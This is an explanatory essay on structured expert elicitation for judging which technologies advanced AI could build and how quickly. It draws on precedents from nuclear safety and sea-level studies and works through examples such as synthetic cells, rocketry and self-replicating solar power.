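# Asking scientists what advanced AI could build: structured expert elicitation of technological feasibility

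## What scientists are asked to judge, and why their judgment is needed

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting quantified judgments, including their uncertainty, from people who know a subject. Regulators and scientists use it when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody can measure in time, such as the chance that a reactor building bursts during an accident, or how much melting ice will raise sea level by 2200. The same procedure can be used to estimate which new technologies advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could build, and how soon. The experts are domain scientists, researchers in the field a technology depends on, such as chemistry, physics or biology. They judge feasibility, which means whether someone could build a defined technology under stated assumptions about physics, resources and time.

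Elicitation can draw on knowledge that a literature review would miss. *We're only in it for the knowledge* quotes a definition by Knol and colleagues, who describe elicitation as making explicit "the published and unpublished knowledge and wisdom of experts". The unpublished knowledge matters here because scientists seldom publish failed experiments. A chemist who has seen one class of reactions fail for ten years knows things about its prospects that no paper records.

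### One claim, two judgments

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, expects the automation of AI research to lead quickly to new physical technologies. Cotra argues that a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AI systems takes over the work of invention, it will likely develop "truly sci-fi technologies", such as molecular nanotechnology, a proposed form of manufacturing in which tiny machines would build products by placing atoms or molecules in chosen positions. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies trends in AI, quotes the passage and separates two judgments in it. The first is how capable AI systems will become once they do their own research, and the second is how hard nanotechnology is to build, even for a very large number of very capable workers.

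Researchers and companies have focused heavily on the capability question. Cotra told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the time between automated AI research and uncontrollably powerful superintelligence is perhaps a year or less. In a statement reprinted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, signatories including chief scientists and cofounders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI say the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". Epoch AI also considers very fast improvement plausible.

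Even granting all of that, it is unclear when nanotechnology could be built. Epoch AI points out that a nuclear weapon is harder to make than an axe, whoever the maker is. More intelligence presumably shortens both jobs, but by how much depends on how much of the work is design, which a fast thinker can speed up, and how much is waiting for a reaction to finish, a cell culture to grow or a factory to be built. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the dangers that very rapid AI progress could bring. The timing matters for policy because a government that expects such a technology two years after research is automated has to prepare controls beforehand, while one that expects it after thirty years can watch and respond.

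AI researchers are not specially qualified to judge how difficult a technology is to build. They know how models learn and how performance grows with computing power, but judging whether a mechanical tip can set down a carbon atom without triggering an unwanted reaction takes knowledge of surface chemistry. Benchmarks don't help much either. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for which somebody already has the answers or a way to check them, and nobody has a worked solution for a molecular assembler. A high score is evidence about the AI but little evidence about the obstacles. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a related difficulty in risk assessment, where many quantities are conditional rates that depend on a set of assumptions, so no single event will ever reveal their true value.

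If an AI were good enough to do the chemistry itself, the opinions of today's chemists would be less relevant to design work. They would remain more relevant to the properties of matter and the duration of experiments, which stay the same whoever is in charge and which chemists know more about than anyone else. But no chemist has ever worked with the equivalent of a million tireless colleagues, so chemists lack expertise in what such an AI could do. A useful question therefore has to supply the AI as an assumption and ask the chemist only about the chemistry.

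### Why an informal poll falls short

The easiest way to consult scientists would be to email a few hundred of them asking when AI will deliver nanotechnology, but their answers would be hard to compare or check, as existing informal exchanges show. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread titled *What if he just said "Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing?"*, one commenter doubts that a million superintelligences could invent nanotechnology in a year with the resources available on Earth. This may not contradict Cotra, whose AI population has a year or two and keeps producing more powerful successors, whereas the commenter fixes the number of systems, the time and the resources. Both could be right, but neither defines the finished technology, so no later event would clearly show whether they were.

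It is just as easy to lose track of uncertainty. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems will be able to sustain themselves physically without people. Cotra considers it more likely than not within 10 years. Lee finds it hard to give a number but names 20 years as the earliest plausible time. They disagree, but averaging 10 and 20 would be meaningless, because Cotra's figure concerns the middle of a probability distribution and Lee's concerns the early edge.

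Even a carefully designed questionnaire can be ambiguous or leave out an answer that experts need. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* reports two complaints from experts consulted about the health risks of two flame retardants. They warned that people might have read the questions differently, and that the questionnaire lacked an "I don't know" option, which they considered very different from low confidence. Lorenz and Fritz found a similar flaw in a study of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. They traced a systematic gap between two sets of estimates to a question that left unclear what respondents should assume.

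### Calibration, conditional forecasts and uplift

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events that a well-calibrated person rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time. Suppose two chemists each make twenty predictions about laboratory syntheses, giving every prediction a 90% probability, and a laboratory then tests them all. Eighteen of the first chemist's predictions come true, or 90%, so this chemist is well calibrated. The second chemist is overconfident, because only twelve predictions, or 60%, come true.

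The difference grows when a technology needs several steps to work in succession. If the overconfident chemist gives each of five independent steps a 90% chance of working, an organiser who relies on those estimates would put the whole chain's chance of success at 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the real chance for each step is 60%, the chain's chance of success is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

Experts tend to be overconfident, even in the exact sciences. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* cites as examples past estimates of the speed of light, the mass of the electron and Avogadro's number (the number of particles in a mole of a substance). It also warns that experts are difficult to check against known data when they assess something that has never been observed and is driven by poorly understood processes. Molecular nanotechnology fits that description fairly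 well. An organiser can test a chemist on reactions that laboratories are about to run, but going from those reactions to a working assembler is still an extrapolation.

A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that something else is true. An example is "If a million AI systems at the level of the best human chemists are available and have ordinary laboratories, there is a 20% chance of a working assembler within five years." Making this forecast doesn't require predicting whether those systems will exist, so a chemist who thinks they are decades away and one who expects them next year can answer the same question.

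Uplift is the increase in what a person or group can do because they have access to an AI system. Measuring it requires comparing what they can do with the AI and without it. Lorenz and Fritz describe a 2025 study in which Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts for the probability that someone with access to a language model would succeed in developing malicious software, against a baseline of 25% without the model. If an expert answered 40%, they would be estimating an uplift of 15 percentage points. Without the baseline, a reader might attribute the whole 40% to the AI.

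### Where formal elicitation came from

The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked for the US military, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds, and between rounds they receive feedback on the group's answers and reasons. RAND staff had already tried combining the forecasts of horse-racing handicappers, which could be checked within a day. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey then asked seven experts for an estimate that could not be checked this way, the number of Hiroshima-type atomic bombs a Soviet attack on the United States would require. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the group consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. Further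 rounds narrowed the range to between 167 and 360. The report stayed secret for ten years.

The highest answer was at first a hundred times the lowest, but by the end it was only about twice the lowest. The organisers wanted such agreement, and Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, state their aim as the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. Only a war could have shown whether the consensus was accurate. Helmer nevertheless had wide ambitions for the approach, and in *Analysis of the Future* (1967) he welcomed a new attitude among planners that would replace "haphazard intuitive gambles" with careful analysis. RAND also published a severe critic, Sackman (1974), who in *Delphi Assessment* judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted more rigorous questionnaires and experiments in its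 place.

Elicitation became stricter when it was used in nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a study of reactor accidents that lacked a comprehensive analysis of its own uncertainty. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* recounts that the criticism that followed led to a new process for the successor study, the Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), known by its report number, NUREG-1150. The 1990 study covers five American power plants and is based on a risk model, which breaks a harmful event into steps, each with an estimated probability or quantity. Operating records could supply some of the numbers. For others there was, in the Commission's words, "little or no experiential data", because severe accidents are rare and researchers don't melt full-size reactor cores as experiments. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, add that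 the information is sometimes obtainable but too expensive.

Seven panels, each with three to ten members, addressed 28 such gaps. One panel estimated how often the seals of coolant pumps fail and how much they leak. Others judged how much hydrogen forms inside the reactor vessel, at what pressure the containment building gives way, and how much radioactive material escapes when molten fuel reacts with concrete. Each expert answered a narrow physical question, and the risk model used the answers to calculate an overall figure, so no panel had to judge how dangerous nuclear power is. Researchers can divide a question about AI and nanotechnology in the same way, with one panel judging the chemistry of placing atoms, for instance, and another judging how fast a factory could copy its own machines.

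Climate scientists have also turned to expert judgment to estimate how fast the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will lose mass as the world warms. Satellites have observed the ice sheets for only about 25 years, too short a time to separate a lasting trend from natural fluctuation, and computer models represent some of the main processes poorly. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer, Kopp and colleagues, 2019) reports the judgments of 22 experts from two workshops held in 2018, one in the United States and one in Britain. Each expert gave estimates, with uncertainty, of snow accumulation, ice discharge and meltwater runoff for three ice sheets and four dates between 2050 and 2300.

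All of these estimates were conditional on one of two scenarios, in which the global temperature levels off in 2100 at either 2 °C or 5 °C above its preindustrial value. The organisers specified temperatures rather than emissions so that ice specialists did not also have to guess how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. For the cooler scenario, the combined median for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2100 was 26 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. For the warmer one, the figures were 51 cm and 178 cm.

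| Assumed warming | Median by 2100 | Exceeded with 5% probability |
|---|---|---|
| +2 °C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| +5 °C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

The right-hand column matters most to people who plan sea walls, and a poll that asked only for best guesses would not have produced it. The experts' uncertainty had also grown since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its assessment in 2013, mainly because of doubts about how ice moves, which shows that more research does not always narrow a range. Bamber and colleagues add that elicitation cannot replace fundamental research into the processes themselves. Lorenz and Fritz have since rerun the panel with language models in place of the experts.

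These precedents only partly support using elicitation for future technologies. The panels on reactors and ice sheets judged things that exist, and could study experiments, simulations and decades of measurements before they answered, whereas a panel on molecular assemblers would judge a machine that nobody has built. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* also found that nearly all the available choices of elicitation method had little empirical support.

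### The stages of an elicitation

Published protocols divide the work differently. The nuclear study had nine steps, while *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* proposes seven. For a question about AI and a new technology, the order is roughly this:

1. **Definition.** The organisers describe the technology precisely enough that a later observer could tell whether it exists, and they state what the AI can do, how many copies run and what equipment they control.
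2. **Choice and briefing of experts.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission drew its panels from industry, academia, its own staff and its contractors, and trained them to recognise overconfidence.
3. **Individual estimates.** Each expert states a range or a probability, with reasons. In the nuclear study this took place in private, after one to four months of preparation.
4. **Discussion and combination.** Experts compare arguments, and the organisers merge the numbers. The nuclear study gave every expert equal weight; the ice-sheet study gave more to those who did better on seed questions, whose answers the organisers could look up.
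5. **Comparison with outcomes.** Where events allow it, someone checks which forecasts came true.
6. **Use.** The estimates enter a risk model or a decision, together with the assumptions behind them.

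## Defining the technology and the AI that is assumed

A scientist who hears the question "could AI build X?" has to guess what counts as X and what the AI can do. Even the word "could" is ambiguous, because it covers four judgments:

- Do the laws of physics allow X to exist and work?
- Does anyone know a route to it, meaning a series of steps that starts from today's tools?
- What materials, energy, equipment and labour would the route need?
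- How long would it take with those resources?

The answers can differ widely for the same technology. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, the engineer and blogger geohot (2026) gives turning lead into gold as an example of what AI could never do, however good its output. Physics allows it, and physicists know how to do it. A lead nucleus that loses three protons in a particle accelerator becomes gold. The obstacle is resources, since an accelerator yields trillionths of a gram. A physicist could therefore answer yes and a gold trader no, even though they agree on every fact.

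If physics rules a technology out, no AI can build it. The lack of a known route is much weaker evidence that an AI couldn't build it, because finding routes is part of the work the AI would do. The long dispute over nanotechnology is partly about whether its critics have found a physical limit or only the lack of a known route. Resources and time depend on each other, since a hundred laboratories may finish sooner than one.

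Researchers can also score such judgments separately. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compares people with a language model on predicting whether a scientific advance will occur, which approach will produce it and when it will become public. A chemist might be good at predicting the approach but bad at predicting the date, and a single combined question would not show this difference.

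### A synthetic cell as an example

The question "Could AI build a synthetic cell?" is ambiguous because the term has no universally accepted definition, as the National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) finds. The report places synthetic cells on a continuum, and at the simple end it includes a fatty bubble with a few enzymes inside, even if the bubble has no genes and cannot reproduce. By that definition, people built synthetic cells years ago. The report sorts synthetic cells by whether they contain genetic material and whether they replicate, which helps regulators choose between chemical and biological safety rules. Forecasters instead need a definition that separates what exists from what doesn't yet.

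The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will scientists successfully create a synthetic cell from chemically synthesized components* (2025) draws such a line with a resolution rule, a statement of what must happen for the answer to be "yes". By 1 January 2035, someone must publish credible evidence of a cell that meets three criteria:

1. Its makers assembled it entirely from chemically synthesised proteins, nucleic acids, lipids and other molecules, with no components extracted from natural cells.
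2. It produces and consumes energy, and it divides into viable offspring.
3. It survives and functions in a defined medium under standard cell culture conditions.

The evidence may come from journals, institutional preprint servers, research institutions' announcements or established science news, if it describes the methods in enough detail to evaluate them. Natural cells with minor synthetic changes don't count, nor do cells that need exotic conditions to stay alive.

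The question closed to forecasters on 1 July 2026. A day later the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and colleagues posted a preprint about SpudCell, a lab-made cell that grows, copies its DNA and divides. The University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) describes it as "assembled entirely from non-living chemical components". Anyone judging the loose question by that description would probably answer yes.

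Under the RAND rule the answer is no. Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* reports that SpudCell's ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins, come from the bacterium *E. coli*. After five rounds of division the cells falter, and only about 30% have inherited the full genome. Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* adds that the genome has no genes for metabolism, so the cell needs a constant supply of food and ribosomes.

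SpudCell also shows where the rule could be tighter. Adamala told Quanta Magazine that she has "a full chemical ingredient list of every component", but knowing every ingredient doesn't mean that each one was chemically synthesised. Manufacturers usually produce enzymes in bacteria and purify them. If the bacterium made the enzyme from an artificial gene, two careful judges could disagree about whether the enzyme was "extracted from existing naturally-occurring cells". The rule also doesn't specify how many generations a cell must produce.

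A hypothetical revision could require the cell to divide at least 20 times in a medium that contains no ribosomes, proteins or nucleic acids. If a cell never makes new copies of a part, each division halves its supply, and after 20 divisions each cell has about a millionth of the original supply (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). A cell that still works must therefore be making the part itself. SpudCell's creators have a looser standard for deciding when the field has reached its goal. Nautilus reports that they borrow a judge's remark about knowing it when he sees it. Researchers can pursue a distant goal with that standard, but it is too vague for scoring forecasts.

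Once the target is fixed, the four judgments become manageable. Bacteria already meet the rule's requirements, so the target is physically possible. For a route, *Roadmap to Building a Cell* (Abil and Danelon, 2020) proposes repeated cycles in which researchers combine working modules, introduce genetic variation and select the versions that perform best. The ribosome is one large gap, and Adamala says in Science News' *No, SpudCells aren't alive* that making ribosomes may be the hardest part of building a cell from the bottom up. An organiser can therefore ask a ribosome specialist how many assembly attempts are likely to be needed and how long each one takes. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has similarly begun to identify milestones and bottlenecks on the way to mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life.

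### Fixing the assumptions about AI

The RAND question has a deadline but doesn't specify what AI forecasters should assume. A forecaster who answers 5% may think the biology is very hard, or may expect little help from AI before 2035.

A July 2026 opinion piece in Epoch AI's newsletter, Gradient Updates, proposed a way to separate the two. Its writers, JS Denain and Anson Ho, suggest that researchers pick a technology and define it concretely, make assumptions about the AI, and then estimate the development time or the resources required. One of their examples is a self-replicating interstellar probe, which they define as a machine that can land in a new star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.

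The assumptions about AI should specify at least how many AI workers there are, how fast and skilled they are, and what physical equipment they have. Denain and Ho, for instance, suggest assuming AIs that can replace any remote worker and that each need the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The number of chips then determines the number of workers, so a million H100s would run a million workers.

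Organisers can easily forget to specify what equipment the AI has, though for a chemist this may be the most important assumption. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* distinguishes three levels: AI that directs human labourers, robot factories that run without people, and nanotechnology. An organiser asking how soon AI could develop nanotechnology can't assume that the AI already has it.

A label such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) cannot replace these details. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that alternative definitions lead to different forecasts. Experts' forecasts for AGI have moved from mid-century toward the near term, while one survey's forecast for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the technology, moved from 2164 to 2116.

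For the synthetic cell, a complete question might read: "From 1 January 2030, one million AI workers match the best human biochemists at everything done on a computer, and run at 100 times human speed. They control 1,000 automated laboratories with equipment on sale today, and suppliers deliver at today's speed. No other technology has improved. How long until a cell meets the rule?" The question holds other technology fixed because scientists who imagine a million AI workers may also imagine better robots and faster deliveries, and each scientist would imagine different improvements.

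Denain and Ho expect the objection that all this has been done before, and reply that existing work mostly measures something else. Economists ask how much AI would raise gross domestic product (GDP), but even a hundredfold rise would not show whether anyone could upload a brain or build a bioweapon. Others point out that fruit fly populations double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply fast, but not that factories can. The work most similar to the proposal is exploratory engineering, which usually lacks explicit assumptions about AI.

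### Exploratory engineering

Ordinary engineers design a product in order to make it, but exploratory engineers only design it, to learn what a future manufacturing process could produce (Vladimir_Nesov, 2010, AI Alignment Forum).

Denain and Ho's first example is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for a rocket's gain in speed:

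Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here vₑ is the exhaust speed, m₀ the rocket's mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without it. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 km/s. Burning hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of roughly 4.4 km/s, so, ignoring air resistance and gravity during the climb, the rocket must weigh about 13 times as much fuelled as empty. Engineers can manage this, with difficulty, by dropping empty stages on the way up. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of about 1 km/s, which raises the ratio to around 73,000, and no one could build such a rocket.

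Arthur C. Clarke proposed the geostationary communications satellite about 19 years before one was launched. A satellite about 36,000 km above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot, and three of them can relay signals around nearly the whole world. Clarke could calculate the height from the law of gravity without knowing how to get a satellite there.

In both cases, people lacked the means to build the technology. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) reports an analysis of early rocketry by Drexler, the engineer best known for proposing nanotechnology. Nobody in the early 20th century had the metalworking skill to build large aerospace vehicles, but engineers understood the physics of propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium structure. That was enough for those who studied the question to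 be confident that orbital flight was possible.

The only public example Denain and Ho know of that adds an assumption about AI is by Damon Binder, a physicist by training and a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* assumes abundant robot labour and calculates how fast a solar power system could reproduce itself. The central quantity is the energy payback time, the time a system needs to generate the energy used to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all its output goes into making more panels, the number of panels can't grow faster than 10% a day, which means doubling about once a week at most.

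Today's large silicon solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. Binder reduces that to roughly ten days, for a system with storage and 1,000 km of power lines, mainly by designing for one year of service instead of 25. The panel becomes a thin plastic film that robots roll out on the ground. Including the energy needed to build the factories raises the doubling time to 13 days, and allowing for construction and processing delays raises it to 16. Even if materials are delayed twelve days at every link in the supply chain, the shortest doubling time for each of the four designs stays between about ten days and a month.

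An organiser can use a calculation this explicit to decide which experts to consult and which uncertainties to leave alone. The batteries depend on a catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, while the design needs it to last a year, but falling back on simpler catalysts would only lower the storage efficiency from about 55% to about 50%. The sectors that Binder leaves out matter more. Robots and computer chips have long supply chains, and Binder accepts that these could hold growth back more than energy does. The estimate also allows for decades of engineering advances, so it covers how fast a finished system could multiply but not how long AI would need to develop it.

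Varying the assumptions is as useful as stating them. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes no new technology and finds that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double its output roughly every year. If it reinvested only half of what it made, doubling would take 20 months. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more people. The person who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* on the Effective Altruism Forum comments that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The same is true of any conditional estimate, because estimating likelihood also requires judging how probable the conditions are.

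But Tsiolkovsky and Clarke are a favorable sample. For each of them there may be dozens of designers whose calculations looked just as convincing and whose machines never worked. Denain and Ho acknowledge that they selected the examples and that a list of all the failures might look far less encouraging. They answer that futurists' overall record isn't so bad, and that their own task is easier than ordinary forecasting because they only need to show a plausible path to the technology, given sufficient resources, without saying when it will exist.

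The second answer works for physics and routes but not for time, which the third step of the procedure asks researchers to estimate. Tsiolkovsky's equation contains no date, and its success is not evidence that anyone could have predicted the 41 years.

### Human-level AI as a lower bound

Denain and Ho suggest analysing an AI system that is weaker than a superintelligence and that people can reason about. This addresses another objection, that nobody can model a superintelligence, any more than a beginner at chess can predict a grandmaster's moves. If researchers can show that a billion AIs, each at least as good as top human experts at nearly every mental task, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter AIs could too. With the same equipment, stronger systems could do at least as much as human-expert AI, in no more time. Economists already argue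 this way when they estimate that AI that merely matches human abilities could raise economic growth above 30% a year.

A smarter system might succeed even if a billion human-level AIs would probably fail. Denain and Ho still think a negative result would be useful, because the debate could then focus on the specific abilities a stronger system would need.

How far a negative result applies to stronger AI depends on the reason for it. Kaveh (2026), writing as a physicist in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects to the chess comparison because one can assume that the smarter player will find a way to win at chess, whereas in the physical world somebody has to haul large amounts of material around the globe, which takes a long time. If a panel rejects a two-year timetable because nobody has thought of a suitable reaction, superintelligence might find one, and the verdict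 would no longer hold. If the panel rejects it because the factory needs more energy than the available power stations can supply in two years, greater intelligence would help only by finding a design that needs less. Organisers should therefore record the reason along with the estimate.

### How much faster would a programme go?

An invented example shows which judgments matter most for time. Suppose that a technology would take human researchers 20 years, of which 8 go into design and 12 into building and testing. AI speeds up the design work 100 times. It speeds up building and testing only 2 times, because metal still has to cool and cells still have to grow. The total is

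8/100 + 12/2 = 0.08 + 6 = 6.08 years,

or about 6.1. Design shrinks from 8 years to a month, yet the whole programme goes only 3.3 times faster. The table gives the total in years for other combinations.

| Speed-up of building and testing | Design 10 times faster | Design 100 times faster | Design 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 12.8 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
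| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Increasing the AI designers' speed from 100 to 1,000 times human speed saves 26 days, while increasing the speed-up for building and testing from 2 to 3 times saves two years. An organiser with limited time should therefore ask experts mostly about building and testing, but should also ask how the 20 years divide between design and building. If design took 12 years and building 8, rather than the reverse, speed-ups of 100 and 2 would give a total of 4.1 years.

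Mundane delays often set the slower factor. geohot, whose company makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone, mentions the three weeks a cargo ship takes from China and the three months it takes to make a computer chip. A company can pay for air freight instead, but chip production is harder to speed up by spending more. A programme that needs eight generations of a custom chip, each based on tests of the one before, would spend two years waiting for chips to be made.

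Parallel work saves time when tests don't depend on each other's results. Suppose 4 of the 12 years of building and testing are independent tests that ten laboratories can share. Those 4 years become 0.4, building and testing falls to 8.4 years, and the total after both speed-ups is 4.3 years instead of 6.1. More laboratories would hardly reduce that further, because each step in the other 8 years needs the previous step's result. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report with a similar conclusion about AI research itself, where limits on parallel work could delay progress even after AI has automated research and development.

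Skipping steps can matter more than either. If reliable simulations removed the need for half of the building and testing, the total would fall to 3.1 years. Binder's solar panel gains most of its speed this way, since the robots leave out the material that would make it last 25 years rather than working 25 times faster. But a team that skips a test may discover a fault only in the finished machine and have to start again. The simple sum also assumes that design ends before building begins, whereas real programmes go back and forth between them. It is still useful for finding the questions that deserve an expert's time, but not for predicting a date.

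### When a scientist rejects the assumption

Some scientists will consider a million tireless expert-level AI workers far-fetched or impossible. They may refuse to answer, or lower their estimates to reflect that doubt. Suppose an organiser asks two chemists for the chance that AI will build some device. The first gives the assumed AI a 2% chance of existing by 2035, and a 30% chance of building the device if it does exist. The second gives it a 60% chance of existing, but only a 1% chance of building the device if it does. If each multiplies the two figures, both will answer 0.6%. A reader could not tell from that number that the first chemist thinks the chemistry fairly tractable and the second thinks it nearly hopeless.

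Studies should ask experts who don't believe the assumption about AI to answer as though it were true, as researchers have done with biologists' forecasts of epidemics, and record their disbelief and the reasons for it separately. Those reasons need checking because some concern the technology itself. For example, a chemist should ignore a doubt that investors will keep paying for AI. But if the chemist thinks that no mind, however capable, can predict how a large molecule will behave without testing it, their answer should include extra years for testing.

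Binder complains that economists usually "deny the premise" when someone asks what full automation would do. Binder's example is a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over ten years, which Binder says is essentially based on AI not improving beyond its 2023 abilities. Doubts about AI's progress may well belong in a forecast of what AI will probably do, but such a forecast doesn't answer the question of what would happen if AI could do all human work.

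Outright disbelief also creates a mathematical problem. The usual definition of a conditional probability divides the chance that the event and the condition both occur by the chance of the condition, which means dividing by zero for someone who gives the condition a probability of exactly zero. An organiser can get around this by leaving AI out of the question and describing only what it would provide. For example, a chemist can answer this question without believing anything about AI: "Suppose that every calculation you ask for comes back correct the next morning, and that a thousand technicians carry out your experiments without mistakes. How long would the experiments take?"

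It is unclear whether the answers are reliable. Tsiolkovsky reasoned well about a machine that nobody could build at the time, but he had an equation to rely on. Biologists have no such equation for predicting what they could do with a million AI colleagues. Direct evidence is scarce because nobody can check an answer that depends on an AI that doesn't exist.

Organisers can at least check for faulty reasoning by changing the assumption and asking again. A scientist who gives a longer time for a million AI workers than for ten thousand with the same equipment has made a mistake. If the time doesn't change, the scientist should be able to name the physical step that sets it, and one who can't may have ignored the AI. Organisers can also compare believers' and sceptics' answers to a narrow question that opinions about AI shouldn't affect, such as how long a cell culture takes to grow. If the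 sceptics consistently give longer times, their disbelief has probably influenced their answers, unless they happen to know more about cell cultures. Answers that pass both checks are consistent but can still be wrong.

A stronger test needs a condition that later comes true. In 2018, someone could have asked structural biologists how much faster they would work if a program predicted most protein structures almost as accurately as experiments. AlphaFold met that condition within a few years, so organisers could now compare the answers of biologists who had doubted such a program was coming with what happened in their laboratories. Organisers can prepare the same kind of test today by collecting conditional forecasts about AI abilities that many scientists consider unlikely but that may arrive within a year or two.

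## Choosing and briefing the experts

Once organisers have specified the technology and the AI, they need people who can judge the physical steps. Surveys about AI often consult people with other expertise. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, regularly questions its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), it asked 277 experts about AI's future role in science and medicine. They were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers, with no separate group of chemists, physicists or biologists. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the organisers wanted prominent people whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult about AI. Surveying such a panel is a sensible way to learn what influential people believe, but it won't show how long it takes to build a ribosome from synthetic parts.

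### Matching people to steps

Most technologies cross specialties. An organiser can list the steps that the definition requires, then look for people who have done the nearest existing thing in a laboratory. For a synthetic cell that meets the RAND rule, the list might look like this:

| Step | Whom to ask | A question for them |
|---|---|---|
| Make the proteins, nucleic acids and lipids chemically | Peptide, nucleic-acid and lipid chemists | How long a molecule can you make, and with how many errors? |
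| Assemble working ribosomes | Ribosome biochemists | How many attempts will it take, and how long is each one? |
| Produce energy from nutrients | Specialists in metabolism | How many enzymes have to work together? |
| Copy the genome and pass it on | Microbiologists who study DNA replication | Why do some daughter cells lose DNA? |
| Grow and divide the membrane | Membrane biophysicists | What makes division fail after a few rounds? |
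| Run the experiments | Laboratory automation engineers | Which operations still need human hands? |

Some of the hardest judgments fall between two rows. The largest RNA molecule in an *E. coli* ribosome is about 2,900 units long, but direct chemical synthesis becomes unreliable after one or two hundred. A ribosome specialist, used to getting RNA from cells or enzymes, might estimate the assembly time as if the RNA were already available. The chemist might never learn that anyone needs such a long piece. One person should therefore check what each group expects to receive from the others.

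The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced a similar problem in a study of reactor coolant leaks, which required knowledge of valves, pipes and risk modelling. The organisers allowed experts to skip questions outside their competence, but few did. Afterwards the experts rated their own expertise in each area from 1 to 5. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) reports that neither the project team nor the reviewers found this very effective. The organisers had not tried giving experts only the questions they were chosen for. That seems safer for a synthetic cell, since a lipid chemist's guess about ribosomes adds little.

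Whether the experts must understand AI depends on the question. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, look for people who know both AI and the field at risk, because their experts must infer from a benchmark task how much a model would help an attacker. They warn that few people know both biology and AI. Many more people qualify when the question tells them what AI to assume, and an AI researcher can explain that assumption to the panel.

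### Separating advocates from judges

In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States both relied on experts and reached significantly different results. The NRC, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute later sponsored a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how such studies should use experts. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, published in 2018, assign these roles among others:

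- Resource experts present data, including its limitations, without arguing for an interpretation.
- Proponents argue for a particular model and defend it against questions.
- Evaluators examine all the relevant data and models, and challenge the proponents.
- Integrators turn that evaluation into a probability distribution that covers the technically defensible interpretations. The same people usually evaluate and integrate.

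Proponents have no say in how much weight each model gets. A seismologist who has spent twenty years on a model probably knows it better than anyone, but that does little to qualify them to decide how much weight rival models should get. Evaluators must "forsake the role of proponent", even when they assess models they built themselves.

One person may take both roles at different times, as long as everyone in the room knows about the switch. In the NRC's experience, scientists who switched openly have revealed weaknesses in their own models and sometimes recommended against using them. But the NRC's 2024 guidance warns that switching completely is psychologically difficult. Both accounts are practitioners' impressions, and neither document reports a controlled comparison.

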